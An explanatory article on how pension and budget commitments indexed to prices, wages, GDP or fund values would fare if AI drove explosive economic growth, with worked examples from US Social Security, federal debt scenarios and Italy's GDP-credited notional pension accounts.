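# Indexing social commitments to output when AI causes GDP to explode

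## What it means to index a commitment, and what explosive growth would do to it

Indexing a payment or a budget means changing it automatically when some measured quantity changes. If a government promises a pension of 1,000 dollars a month, legislators can vote on a new figure every year, or they can write into the law that the pension rises with consumer prices, average wages or the size of the economy. Governments make similar promises about benefits, public services and foreign aid, and there are proposals to share the wealth from AI by similar rules. While an economy grows by 2 percent a year, the choice of index makes little difference from one year to the next. Some economists think that AI could make output grow by 30 percent a year. At that pace, depending on the index, a pension system could within a decade shrink to a negligible share of output or need a sum equal to most of the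 country's wages.

### Four pegs

A payment's peg is the quantity a rule ties it to, and four pegs are common. Price indexing raises a payment with consumer prices, so a pensioner can buy the same goods every year, however rich everyone else becomes. Wage indexing raises it with average wages. A GDP-share peg sets a payment or budget at a constant percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The fourth peg is the value of a state-owned investment fund, which is often built from oil or mineral revenue and then known as a sovereign wealth fund. A payout rule sets how much the state may take out each year, say 4 percent of the fund's value, so the payment depends on what the fund owns and what those assets earn.

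Nominal GDP adds up output at current prices, while real GDP removes inflation to measure the volume of output. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), American nominal GDP rose at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in that quarter and real GDP at 4.3 percent; higher prices account for the difference. Budgets are in current dollars, so a percentage of GDP means a percentage of nominal GDP. Consumer prices rose at 2.1 percent in the same quarter. If those rates lasted a year, a program indexed to consumer prices that cost 10 percent of GDP at the start would cost 9.6 percent at the end. Explosive growth, however, always refers to real output, so 30 percent inflation with no extra goods would not count.

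The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a US capital share of 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023, which leaves labor with 67 percent and 58 percent. The labor share matters for indexing because payroll taxes fund many pension systems. The state levies these taxes on the contribution base, which is a part of wages, not of GDP. This distinction doesn't matter as long as wages and GDP grow together.

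### The dispute over explosive growth

Explosive growth means real output growing many times faster than it does today. It has no agreed threshold, but 30 percent a year is commonly used. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that rate possible by the end of this decade, in a forecast that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists among its growth scenarios. Output doubles every 2.6 years at 30 percent annual growth, compared with every 35 years at 2 percent.

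The argument that AI could cause explosive growth is that it could remove labor as the limit on output. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the output of an industrial economy as Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labor. Firms can build more capital but not more workers, so labor is the bottleneck. That is why wages rose along with output, which grew about twentyfold after the Industrial Revolution. If AI systems and robots could do whatever workers do, the formula would become Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is the machines that substitute for workers. Firms could build as many of these machines as they could pay for, so no input would be in fixed supply. Technology would also improve faster, because the machines would do research too.

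In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham makes a rough calculation of how fast GDP could grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can do every task a human can do, including physical tasks. Cunningham supposes that the United States has 100 million human-equivalents of AGI around 2030 and that their number doubles every year, so that before long the effective labor force doubles every year too. Cunningham estimates that the extra labor alone would raise GDP by a third each year. That is too low on the essay's own assumptions, because if output varies with labor to the power of two-thirds, doubling labor raises output by 59 percent. Capital would grow as well, and Cunningham concludes that GDP would soon roughly double every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson estimated growth of 45 percent a year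 for an economy in which AI does all human tasks. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats Hanson's figure but treats that case as largely outside its scope.

Most of the doubt attaches to the word "all". Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks, each of them essential, so that the scarcest tasks hold back the rest; they call these weak links. If machines take over some tasks and perform them infinitely well, output rises by the factor

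(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks used to earn and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive labor (about a third of GDP) would raise GDP by 18 percent. That is a single step up and not a yearly rate.

Their simulations over time give a wider range. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even then, a few tasks that machines can never do would stop the explosion. Growth would fall back toward the rate at which people get better at those tasks, an example of Baumol's cost disease.

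The historical record gives some support to those who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, infers that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. But no computer of the past fifty years could do every task, so the record doesn't show what would happen if one did. Cunningham replies to the weak-links argument that an economy with a human bottleneck does not yet have AGI. This is true by definition, and it makes much of the dispute one about timing, since Jones and Tonetti also get explosive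 growth once machines take over the last essential task. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios.

A separate objection is that firms may take decades to adopt AI, as they did to reorganize around electricity. Cunningham replies that if potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years, and an economy that closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year will still have more than doubled. This reply works only if potential output does double every year, which is the point in dispute.

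Economists in general do not expect explosive growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast American growth. The median economist expected 2.5 percent a year, both around 2030 and around 2050. Told to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast no more than 3.5 percent for the years before 2050, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3 percent. The economists cited slow diffusion, an aging population, and limits on energy and chips. The scenario does not assume that AI surpasses people at every task, so weak links could still hold back growth, and the forecasts do not settle what full automation would do. For that case, Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate a roughly 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can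 broadly substitute for human labor.

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025), of the research organization RAND, ran many simulations of two economies up to 2045, one with AI only as a tool and one with AI agents that replace workers. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, but only 2.6 points faster in the median run. A minority of runs pulled up the average: where agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, the lead reached 25 points or more by 2045. The model assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing, so its results are best read as an upper bound.

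### Growth in 2026

Growth so far is far from explosive. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts quarterly growth rates for the United States since early 2025, which range from 0.1 percent to 4.3 percent, with the high in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives an average of 3.1 percent since 1947 and notes that AI investment is very large, but that much of the money goes on imports, which do not count toward American GDP. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 2.3 percent in the United States and 3.1 percent in the world in 2026, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

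Most published estimates of what AI will add to growth are far below 30 percent a year. The White House chapter collects studies that estimate AI will raise the level of GDP by about 1 to 45 percent, usually after ten years. Even 45 percent over ten years is less than 4 percentage points a year. A commitment designed for annual growth of 30 percent is therefore insurance against an event that most forecasters think unlikely. If we know what would happen to wages in that event, we can calculate how the common pegs would behave.

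### What would happen to wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a theoretical chapter by a Yale economist, has the clearest result on this point. It divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food or advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay as it is while everything else expands. In the model, AGI makes it possible to do any work with computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

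In the simplest version all work is bottleneck work. Let Q be the economy's computing power and H the computing power it would take to replicate everything that workers do. Output becomes A(Q + H), where A is the output that one unit of computing power yields. An hour of work is now worth the computing power it saves. Total wages are A × H, and the labor share is

H / (Q + H)

H stays fixed while Q grows without limit, so the labor share tends to zero. Supplementary work does not prevent this, because employers would automate that work too if its wage exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

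Wages can stay above zero even if labor's share of output falls to zero. Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, provided that labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs; competition for land or energy could break this result. But wages grow more slowly than GDP. If machines also do the science, output grows at g(1 + 1/β) and technology and wages grow at g/β, where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grew 20 percent a year and β were 2, output would grow 30 percent a year and wages 10 percent.

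These statements describe a distant limit and give no date for reaching it. Restrepo equates a person's work with between 10^15 and 10^18 computing operations a second, or at least 10^24 for a population in the billions. A few years ago, all the world's computers together could perform an estimated total of about 10^21. The labor share could therefore stay high for a long time and then fall fast. For a pension system financed by payroll taxes, though, the direction matters more than the timing.

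### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose that a commitment starts at a share s of GDP and grows at a rate i each year, while GDP grows at a rate g. After t years its share of GDP is

s × ((1 + i)/(1 + g))^t

The rates i and g must both be real or both be nominal. The rate i applies to the total bill, so it includes any growth in the number of recipients. If that number is constant, i is zero in real terms under price indexing and equals real wage growth under wage indexing. Under a GDP-share peg, i equals g, so the share stays at s.

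In an example that illustrates the formula, GDP starts at 100, wages at 60 and pensions at 10, all in constant prices. For ten years GDP grows by 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent, while the numbers of workers and pensioners stay constant. GDP ends at 1,379 and wages at 156, so the labor share falls from 60 percent to 11 percent. The table compares the result with an ordinary decade in which GDP and wages both grow by 2 percent a year.

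| Pensions rise with | Ordinary decade: share of GDP | Ordinary decade: share of wages | Explosive decade: share of GDP | Explosive decade: share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 8.2% | 13.7% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Wages | 10% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 16.7% |
| GDP | 10% | 16.7% | 10% | 89% |

In the ordinary decade, the choice among the three rules matters little. In the explosive decade, price-indexed pensions fall to 0.7 percent of GDP. They still buy as much as before, but they lose about 60 percent of their value relative to the average wage, and far more relative to GDP per person. Wage-indexed pensions keep pace with wages but still fall to 1.9 percent of GDP, because wages grow more slowly than GDP.

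Pensions pegged to GDP rise nearly fourteenfold, from 10 to 138. Funding them through payroll taxes alone would take 89 percent of all wages, up from a sixth. The country can still easily afford them, because income other than wages has reached 1,223 and a tax of about 11 percent on it would cover the whole bill. The GDP peg fails in this example only because pensions grow with GDP while the payroll taxes that fund them grow with wages.

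Assuming a constant workforce makes wage indexing look better than it is. If average wages rise while fewer people earn them, wage-indexed pensions grow faster than the total wages that fund them. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' median forecast under rapid AI progress is that the share of American adults in the labor force will fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. The same proportional fall in the example's workforce would raise the cost of wage-indexed pensions from 16.7 to 18.8 percent of wages, a noticeable increase but still far below 89 percent.

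A payment from a fund has no fixed place in the table, since its growth depends on the fund's returns. A fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year needs a real return of about 6 percent for the payout to keep up with GDP growth of 2 percent a year, and about 35 percent to keep up with growth of 30 percent. Shares in the companies that own the computing power might earn that much in an economy like Restrepo's, but ordinary bonds bought before the boom would not.

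### Delay

Every index also lags, because statisticians need time to measure the economy and governments need time to set a budget. The first figures are also provisional. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent in October and at 4.3 percent in late November. A rule may therefore use GDP from two years earlier, which is mostly settled.

When GDP grows by 2 percent a year, a payment pegged to GDP from two years ago is only 4 percent smaller than one pegged to current GDP, since 1/1.02² is about 0.96. At 30 percent growth, it is 41 percent smaller for as long as that growth lasts. A budget meant to be 10 percent of GDP would then be 5.9 percent. Wage indexing with the same lag pays 17 percent too little when wages grow by 10 percent a year. With price indexing, the loss depends on inflation rather than GDP growth, so if inflation is 2 percent,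 a two-year lag costs a pensioner 4 percent of the payment in either economy.

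## US Social Security and the federal budget

Social Security, the American public pension program, ties a worker's future benefit to average wages until about age 60 and to consumer prices from age 62, when the worker can first claim. A 12.4 percent payroll tax, split between employers and employees, covers most of the cost. The tax applies only to earnings below an annual limit, which also rises with average wages.

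### From earnings to a monthly benefit

To calculate a retirement benefit, the Social Security Administration first adjusts the worker's past earnings to a recent wage level. For someone who turns 62 in 2026, that level is the 2024 national average wage of $69,846.57, according to the agency's *Automatic Determinations*. If the average wage in an earlier year was half as high, the agency doubles what the worker earned that year. Earnings from 2024 onward count at face value. The agency then takes the 35 years with the highest adjusted earnings and computes a monthly average.

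A schedule with three brackets turns this amount into a benefit. It pays 90 percent of the first 1,286 dollars, 32 percent of earnings between 1,286 and 7,749 dollars, and 15 percent of the rest. The law fixes the percentages, while the dollar thresholds move each year with average wages. One worker in the Social Security Administration's *Benefit Calculation Examples for Workers Retiring in 2026* has indexed earnings of 5,825 dollars a month, which gives

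0.90 × 1,286 + 0.32 × (5,825 − 1,286) = 2,610 dollars

This worker actually receives 1,826 dollars, because claiming at 62 instead of 67 costs 30 percent.

From age 62 on, a worker's basic benefit is adjusted only for prices. Another worker in the same examples reached that age in 2021 with a basic benefit of $3,317, and five annual price adjustments had raised it by 25 percent, to $4,152, by 2026. Over the same period, the first threshold for new retirees rose by 29 percent because it follows wages.

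Since earnings and thresholds move together, each generation gets roughly the same replacement rate, which is the benefit as a percentage of earlier earnings. For an average earner, this rate is about 42 percent (Cogan and Heil, 2023, *Social Security Wage Indexing Revisited*).

The switch from wage to price indexing makes little difference when wages grow slowly. From 1983 to 2023, wages grew about 1.07 percentage points a year faster than prices, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024). At that pace, someone who retires ten years after an otherwise identical worker gets a real benefit 11 percent higher. If real wages instead grew by 10 percent a year, the later retiree would get 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times, as much as the earlier one in the same year, because the earlier retiree's benefit would have risen only with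 prices. If they retired twenty years apart, the ratio would be 6.7.

Even new retirees' benefits would fall behind wages. A worker who claims at 67 gets a benefit based on the average wage from seven years earlier, plus price adjustments. If real wages grow 10 percent a year, they nearly double in seven years, so the benefit would replace only about half the usual share of current pay. High earnings in the last years of work would offset a little of the loss, since they count at face value.

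If average wages fall, the formula cuts new benefits. Suppose the average wage drops by 10 percent between 2024 and 2025. For people who turn 62 in 2027, the agency restates past earnings 10 percent lower and reduces the thresholds by 10 percent. The benefit of 2,610 dollars becomes 2,349 dollars. Someone one year older with the same career keeps the full amount. The cut lasts for life, even if wages recover a year later, because the benefit follows prices from then on.

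People who have already retired are protected from falling wages only while Social Security's trust fund, the reserve that covers the gap between tax revenue and benefits, is large enough. Once it holds less than 20 percent of a year's costs, a 1983 provision ties their annual benefit increase to wages or prices, whichever rises less, according to the Congressional Research Service. Shin (2026) projects in *Social Security Outlook, June 2026* that the fund will run out in February 2035, so a fall in wages in the 2030s could affect current retirees too.

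### How the 1972 law counted inflation twice

Until 1972, benefits rose only when Congress voted to raise them. The Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund Part II* (2023) points out that growth therefore reduced the cost of existing benefits relative to wages. The program's financial planners also assumed that wages would never rise. According to a 1994 review by the Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue, wage growth kept producing unexpected surpluses, which Congress spent on further benefit increases.

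The 1972 law made benefit increases automatic. Benefits for people already retired rose with consumer prices, as intended. But Congress applied the same price adjustment to the table that set benefits for future retirees. Those benefits were calculated as a percentage of a worker's average past wages, in unadjusted dollars. Inflation therefore raised future benefits twice, by pushing up wages and by pushing up the percentage.

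If r is the percentage and W is average past wages, a new benefit is r × W. If prices and wages both rise by 8 percent a year for long enough that the career average rises at the same rate, r and W each rise by 8 percent a year. The new benefit then rises by 1.08² − 1, or 16.6 percent, a year, and r more than doubles in ten years. In practice the error was smaller, because rising wages also moved more of a worker's earnings into brackets with lower percentages. This offset the error fully only if wages grew much faster than prices. The law's financing was based on the assumption that wages would grow about twice as fast as prices, as they had in the 1950s and 1960s.

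In the 1970s inflation averaged nearly 8 percent and wages did not keep up. Cogan and Heil report that the replacement rate for the average new retiree rose from 29 percent to 44 percent in the decade to 1977. Both the formula and the increases of 15, 10 and 20 percent that Congress voted between 1970 and 1972 contributed to the rise. Left unchanged, the formula would have kept pushing benefits up until many people received more in retirement than they had earned at work. By the middle of the decade, long-run costs exceeded projected income by more than half, and the funds were due to run out in the early 1980s.

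In September 1970, Social Security's own actuaries calculated that one extra percentage point of inflation, with real wage growth unchanged, would raise the program's average costs by 21 percent, according to *It’s Fine to Embrace FDR’s Vision of Social Security*, an essay that argues for a smaller program. The essay reports finding no clear discussion of this risk in the congressional record.

Congress repaired the formula in December 1977 and raised payroll taxes. The new law adjusted past wages to current wage levels, fixed the percentages at 90, 32 and 15, and let only the thresholds rise with wages, so that inflation entered the calculation only once. Congress set the new benefits only about 5 percent below what the faulty formula would have produced in 1979, so much of the accidental increase became permanent.

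The cut applied to people who had not yet reached 62. Anyone born before 1917 kept the old formula, but Cogan and Heil estimate that a typical 59-year-old in 1977 eventually received 26 percent less than they would have under the 1972 law. People born between 1917 and 1921 campaigned for years against this dip in benefits, known as the notch. The 1994 commission concluded that their benefits were fair and that people born earlier had received too much. Congress had designed the 1972 rule for the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s and had to replace it after five years, and the dispute over the change continued for more than a decade.

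### Prices instead of wages

Congress could have repaired the benefit formula by indexing it to prices. In 1976 a panel led by William Hsiao proposed adjusting both past earnings and the formula's thresholds for consumer prices. New benefits would still have grown in real terms, because workers with higher real wages would have earned higher benefits. But benefits would have grown more slowly than wages, because a growing share of earnings would have fallen in the 32 and 15 percent brackets.

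In 2001, a presidential commission proposed a stricter version, known as pure price indexing. It keeps the present calculation but shrinks the three percentages every year by the ratio of price growth to wage growth, so that an average worker's real benefit never rises. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if this began in 2035, workers born in 2010 would have percentages of 58, 21 and 10, and benefits 35.5 percent lower than under current law. Social Security's actuaries estimated in 2023 that pure price indexing would close about 80 percent of the program's long-run shortfall.

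Supporters of price indexing argue that it is fairer between generations. Under wage indexing, two people who earned the same real wages and paid the same taxes get different benefits if one retires in a later year. The Hsiao panel also objected to promises that would "commit our sons and daughters to a higher tax rate" than their parents would accept. Under price indexing, future Congresses could still raise benefits if they thought the increases affordable.

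Cogan and Heil used survey data on household incomes to estimate what retirees would have lost if Congress had chosen price indexing in 1977. Under pure price indexing, the median real income of older households would have risen by 74 percent between 1982 and 2018, compared with 85 percent under wage indexing, and Social Security would now be running a surplus. Prices rose more than wages between 1977 and 1991, so price indexing would at first have paid more. The loss they find is small because wages grew slowly, so the estimate can't be applied to a boom.

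The case for wage indexing is that a pension should keep retirees' living standards in line with those of workers. The poorest older people would lose most from a change to price indexing, because Social Security provides 83 percent of income for the lowest-income fifth of older people. The Congressional Research Service notes that some forms of price indexing would keep cutting benefits relative to current law even as the program's finances improved.

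If real wages grew by 10 percent a year, pure price indexing would reduce the benefit formula's percentages to about 35, 12 and 6 within a decade, and an average earner's replacement rate from 42 to 16 percent. That is a deeper cut than the Congressional Research Service finds after nearly four decades of ordinary growth. But current law already indexes people's benefits to prices rather than wages once they turn 62, and price indexing would only extend this to those who retire later.

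### What AI would do to Social Security's finances

Cogan and Heil write the balance of a pension system that pays benefits out of current taxes as

b/y = t × P/R

where b is the average benefit, y the average taxed wage, t the tax rate, P the number of workers and R the number of recipients. Wage indexing keeps b/y roughly constant, so the necessary tax rate depends mainly on how many workers there are for each retiree. Higher wages bring in more tax, but they also raise benefits.

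Faster wage growth from AI would only slightly improve Social Security's finances, according to estimates by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security* (Shin 2025) adds 0.1 percentage points to annual real wage growth, phased in over twenty years. This amounts to gains from generative AI more than twice as large as those already in the group's baseline, and would make the average wage 7 percent higher by 2100. The 75-year shortfall would shrink by about 4 percent, from 4.20 to 4.05 percent of taxable wages, and the trust fund would still run out in 2034. The improvement comes from people who have already retired, because their benefits don't rise with wages. Shin's June 2026 update raises the baseline shortfall to 4.65 percent.

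At much higher growth rates, the same effect would be large. Suppose that equal numbers of people retire every year and that each draws benefits for twenty years. When real wages grow by 1.07 percent a year, the average retiree's benefit is about 91 percent of a new retiree's. After twenty years of 10 percent growth, it is 47 percent. Social Security would then cost about half as much relative to wages, which would more than eliminate the shortfall. All of that saving would come from older retirees, whose benefits would fall behind wages.

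Halving the number of workers per retiree would cancel this gain, and longer lives would add to the cost. Reason (2026) suggests that medical advances could be the deciding factor if wage gains and job losses roughly offset each other.

### Four scenarios for federal debt

Social Security makes up nearly a quarter of federal spending, excluding interest. Other programs follow different rules. Congress sets discretionary spending, which includes defense, research and transportation, through annual votes. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036.

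The 2023 edition of the Congressional Budget Office's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* projected that debt would reach 181 percent of GDP after thirty years. Debt would reach 137 percent if annual productivity growth were half a percentage point higher, and 228 percent if it were half a point lower.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) build on this work. Their baseline is the office's latest projection, in which debt reaches 175 percent of GDP after thirty years. That projection already includes a boost from AI of 0.1 points a year over the coming decade. They add four scenarios but don't assign them probabilities. Productivity here means output from given amounts of labor and capital. The last column shows the change in debt from the baseline, in percentage points of GDP.

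| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth for everyone | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | −39 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labor force participation down 1 point | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | +16% | −49 |
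| Capital takes the gains | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, labor force participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | −49 |

To estimate the effect of growth for everyone, Dynan and colleagues take the changes that the Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2025 for an extra half point of productivity growth and apply them to the 2026 baseline. The office's growth scenarios assume that extra growth never raises discretionary spending, but Dynan and colleagues let that spending rise with inflation for ten years and then, after a transition, with GDP.

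Of the 39 points by which debt falls, 30 come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP and 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. The other 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, minus the cost of higher interest rates. The method assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If they did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

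The spending result follows from how each program responds to growth. New Social Security benefits rise with wages, but existing ones do not. The office assumes that growth does not affect Medicare, the health program for older people, for ten years and that Medicare spending per person then grows as fast as GDP. Fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the health program for the poor, when incomes rise. The office also assumes that growth has no effect on veterans' benefits, food assistance and several other programs, so spending on them shrinks relative to GDP.

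When only the richest fifth gains, debt falls more, because that group pays an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. Dynan and colleagues do not estimate the scenario with job losses separately. They assume that GDP is the same as without the losses and leave out the extra benefits that jobless people would claim, so 49 points is probably too optimistic for that scenario.

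The scenario in which the gains go to capital has twice as much extra growth but saves no more, because the extra income is taxed at a lower rate. The calculation applies a rate of 10 percent to income from new investments that just cover their cost of funding, and 28 percent to income from existing assets and exceptional profits. It weights the two equally, which gives 19 percent, and lowers the result to 15 percent to allow for evasion. If the richest fifth received the same extra income from both labor and capital, it would be taxed at 25.9 percent and debt would fall by 94 points, to below today's level. The 45-point difference between these two cases is larger than the whole saving in the scenario of growth for everyone. These tax rates are rough, but they show that a government could miss much of the revenue from an AI boom if most of the income went to capital.

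Social Security's wage indexing would also give new retirees no share of the economy's 35 percent growth, because wages do not rise in this scenario. People who lost their jobs and stayed out of work for years would build up smaller benefits.

In other models too, growth does not guarantee stable debt. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports on scenarios from the Budget Lab at Yale. Debt levels off relative to GDP in the most optimistic scenario, which has strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

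### Would Congress keep the savings?

Dynan and colleagues think their result may be "at least partly illusory", because the saving depends on Congress letting most programs shrink relative to the economy, which it has not done in the past. Over six decades, neither nondefense discretionary spending nor spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the major health programs has shown a trend relative to GDP. Defense spending has shown none over three decades. Federal revenue has also stayed roughly level as a share of GDP for sixty years. In effect, Congress has pegged much of the budget to GDP, although no law requires it to.

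They also doubt that voters become easier to satisfy as incomes rise. Median real income per person is more than 50 percent higher than it was fifty years ago, yet there is little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits. A panel that included Dynan reached a similar view in *Whither the federal budget?* (Dynan, Smetters and Zentner 2026), expecting faster growth to bring higher entitlement spending.

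The opposing view is that public benefits should guarantee a minimum and need not keep up with average incomes. On this view the saving is real, because a retiree whose pension buys as much as before has lost nothing. Dynan and colleagues add that many retirees own shares and would gain from an AI boom. The argument works better for cash benefits than for services. If real wages grow by 10 percent a year, a school or care home whose budget rises only with prices can pay for 39 percent of its original staff after ten years. Maintaining a minimum level of service would then require a budget that rises with wages, unless machines took over the work.

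All four scenarios fall far short of explosive growth. The largest raises GDP by 35 percent over thirty years. An economy growing 30 percent a year would get that far ahead of an ordinary one in about fifteen months. Within ten years, discretionary spending that rose only with inflation would drop from 6.1 percent of GDP to 0.4 percent. A debt of 101 percent of GDP would drop to about 7 percent if its real value stayed the same, but keeping it the same would require either low interest rates or large budget surpluses to pay the interest.

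Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could set automatic triggers in advance. For example, the government could start buying company shares once capital's share of national income passed a preset level. Such a rule would respond to the shift in income, which the Social Security formula does not account for. It would also avoid a danger they see in waiting for proof, because the owners of capital may by then have enough political influence to block a response.

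## Pensions credited with GDP growth in Italy

Italy ties workers' future pensions directly to GDP. The state records each worker's contributions in a personal account and adds a return every year, as a bank adds interest. The accounts are notional, meaning that they hold no money. Contributions go straight to today's pensioners, which makes the system pay-as-you-go. Employees and their employers together contribute 33 percent of wages.

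Parliament introduced the accounts in 1995 for people who started work from 1996 onward, and a 2011 reform extended them to everyone's later contributions. In *Demographic and Workforce Projections in Italy and Sweden*, Nisticò, Olivelli and Caldaroni (2025) do not expect all new pensions to depend entirely on the accounts until the second half of the 2030s.

### From account to pension

If M(t) is the balance at the end of year t and C(t) the contributions made that year, then

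M(t) = M(t − 1) × (1 + r(t)) + C(t)

The return r is the average annual growth of nominal GDP over the previous five years. With Y as nominal GDP,

1 + r(t) = (Y(t − 1)/Y(t − 6))^(1/5)

The return for 2024 was 3.6622 percent, according to *Tasso annuo di capitalizzazione per la rivalutazione dei montanti contributivi* (2024), a note from ISTAT, the national statistics office.

At retirement, the pension agency multiplies the balance by a coefficient that rises with the worker's age. At 67 the coefficient was 5.608 percent in 2025 and 2026, so a balance of 300,000 euros gave a pension of 16,824 euros a year. According to the Italian Ministry of Economy and Finance's *2024 Ageing Report Italy* (2024), the coefficients depend mainly on life expectancy and the chance of leaving a surviving spouse. The state updates them every two years. Those for 2027 and 2028 are lower, and Il Sole 24 Ore's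 *Pensioni, dal 2027 assegni più bassi con i nuovi coefficienti* (2026) puts the loss for people who take an old-age pension at up to 620 euros a year.

After retirement, a pension rises with consumer prices. The coefficients already assume real growth of 1.5 percent a year, which makes the first pension larger in exchange for no real increases later. Under the general rule, the part of a pension below four times the minimum pension rises by the full rate of inflation. The part between four and five times the minimum rises by 90 percent of inflation, and anything above that by 75 percent. Governments often suspend this rule. In 2023, the largest pensions rose by only 32 percent of inflation. According to the ministry, every such exception so far aimed to reduce spending. Libero Quotidiano's *Pensioni, rivalutazione più alta del previsto nel 2027* (2026) reports that the budget law for 2027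 changes the mechanism again, possibly at the expense of people with medium and large pensions.

### When the return turned negative

The five-year average reacts slowly. In 2009 Italy's real output fell by more than 5 percent, yet the accounts earned 3.3 percent because the average covered the years before the crisis. Returns then shrank for several years, and in 2014 the average turned negative, at −0.19 percent. A balance of 300,000 euros would have lost 578 euros, or roughly 30 euros of pension a year. INPS, the national pension agency, lists the yearly returns in its message *Liquidazione delle pensioni con decorrenza nel 2026* (2026).

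In May 2015 the government decreed that pension balances could never shrink. A negative return now counts as zero, and the state deducts the loss from later returns. Parliament waived the deduction for the 2014 loss.

The pandemic pushed the average below zero again, to −0.0215 percent for 2021. QuiFinanza's *Pensioni, impatto PIL renderà l'assegno più magro* (2021) reported that the fall in GDP would make pensions smaller. The floor held the return at zero, but this time the state recovered the loss a year later. The return for 2022 should have been 0.9973 percent, and INPS lists 0.9756 percent, which is exactly what the deduction gives:

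1.009973 × 0.999785 = 1.009756

The floor therefore postpones a loss but does not cancel it, except for the loss that Parliament forgave in 2014.

The depressed GDP of 2020, which made the average low in 2021, now makes it unusually high because the five-year period starts from that year. The period also includes the high inflation of 2022 and 2023. The return for 2026 is 6.3359 percent, compared with 4.0445 percent for 2025, according to Zazoom's *Pensioni 2027 rivalutazione record del montante contributivo 6,33%* (2026). This is the highest return in the accounts' history, even though Italy is not having a boom. Since the new return counts only for pensions that start from 2027, a worker who retires in January 2027 instead of December 2026 has a balance about 6 percent larger, though the lower coefficients offset part of the gain.

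### The return that contributions can pay for

Paul Samuelson in 1958 and Henry Aaron in 1966 worked out what return a pay-as-you-go system can afford. Suppose that one generation of workers pays a share τ of its total wages W(t) into the system. When these workers retire, the next generation pays in τ × W(t + 1), and that is all the money available for their pensions. Their return is therefore

W(t + 1)/W(t) − 1

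A pay-as-you-go pension system can sustain a return equal to the growth rate of total wages, or more exactly of the contribution base. This rate combines growth in average wages with growth in the number of workers. A system that promises a higher return needs a reserve, higher contribution rates or money from other taxes.

GDP growth is a good substitute for this rate as long as wages are a constant share of GDP. It has an advantage over the growth of average wages because it also reflects the number of workers. The OECD expects Italy's working-age population to shrink by more than a third by 2060. Fewer workers will mean slower GDP growth, which will lower returns without a vote in Parliament.

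GDP growth fails as a substitute for growth in the contribution base if GDP outgrows wages. If GDP grew by 30 percent a year, one euro contributed twenty years before payout would become 190 euros in the worker's account. If wages meanwhile grew by 10 percent a year and the number of workers stayed constant, contributions that once totaled one euro would total only 6.70 euros. Nisticò and colleagues write that notional accounts keep a pension system solvent in virtually any economic scenario, but this is true only if the return credited to accounts follows the contribution base.

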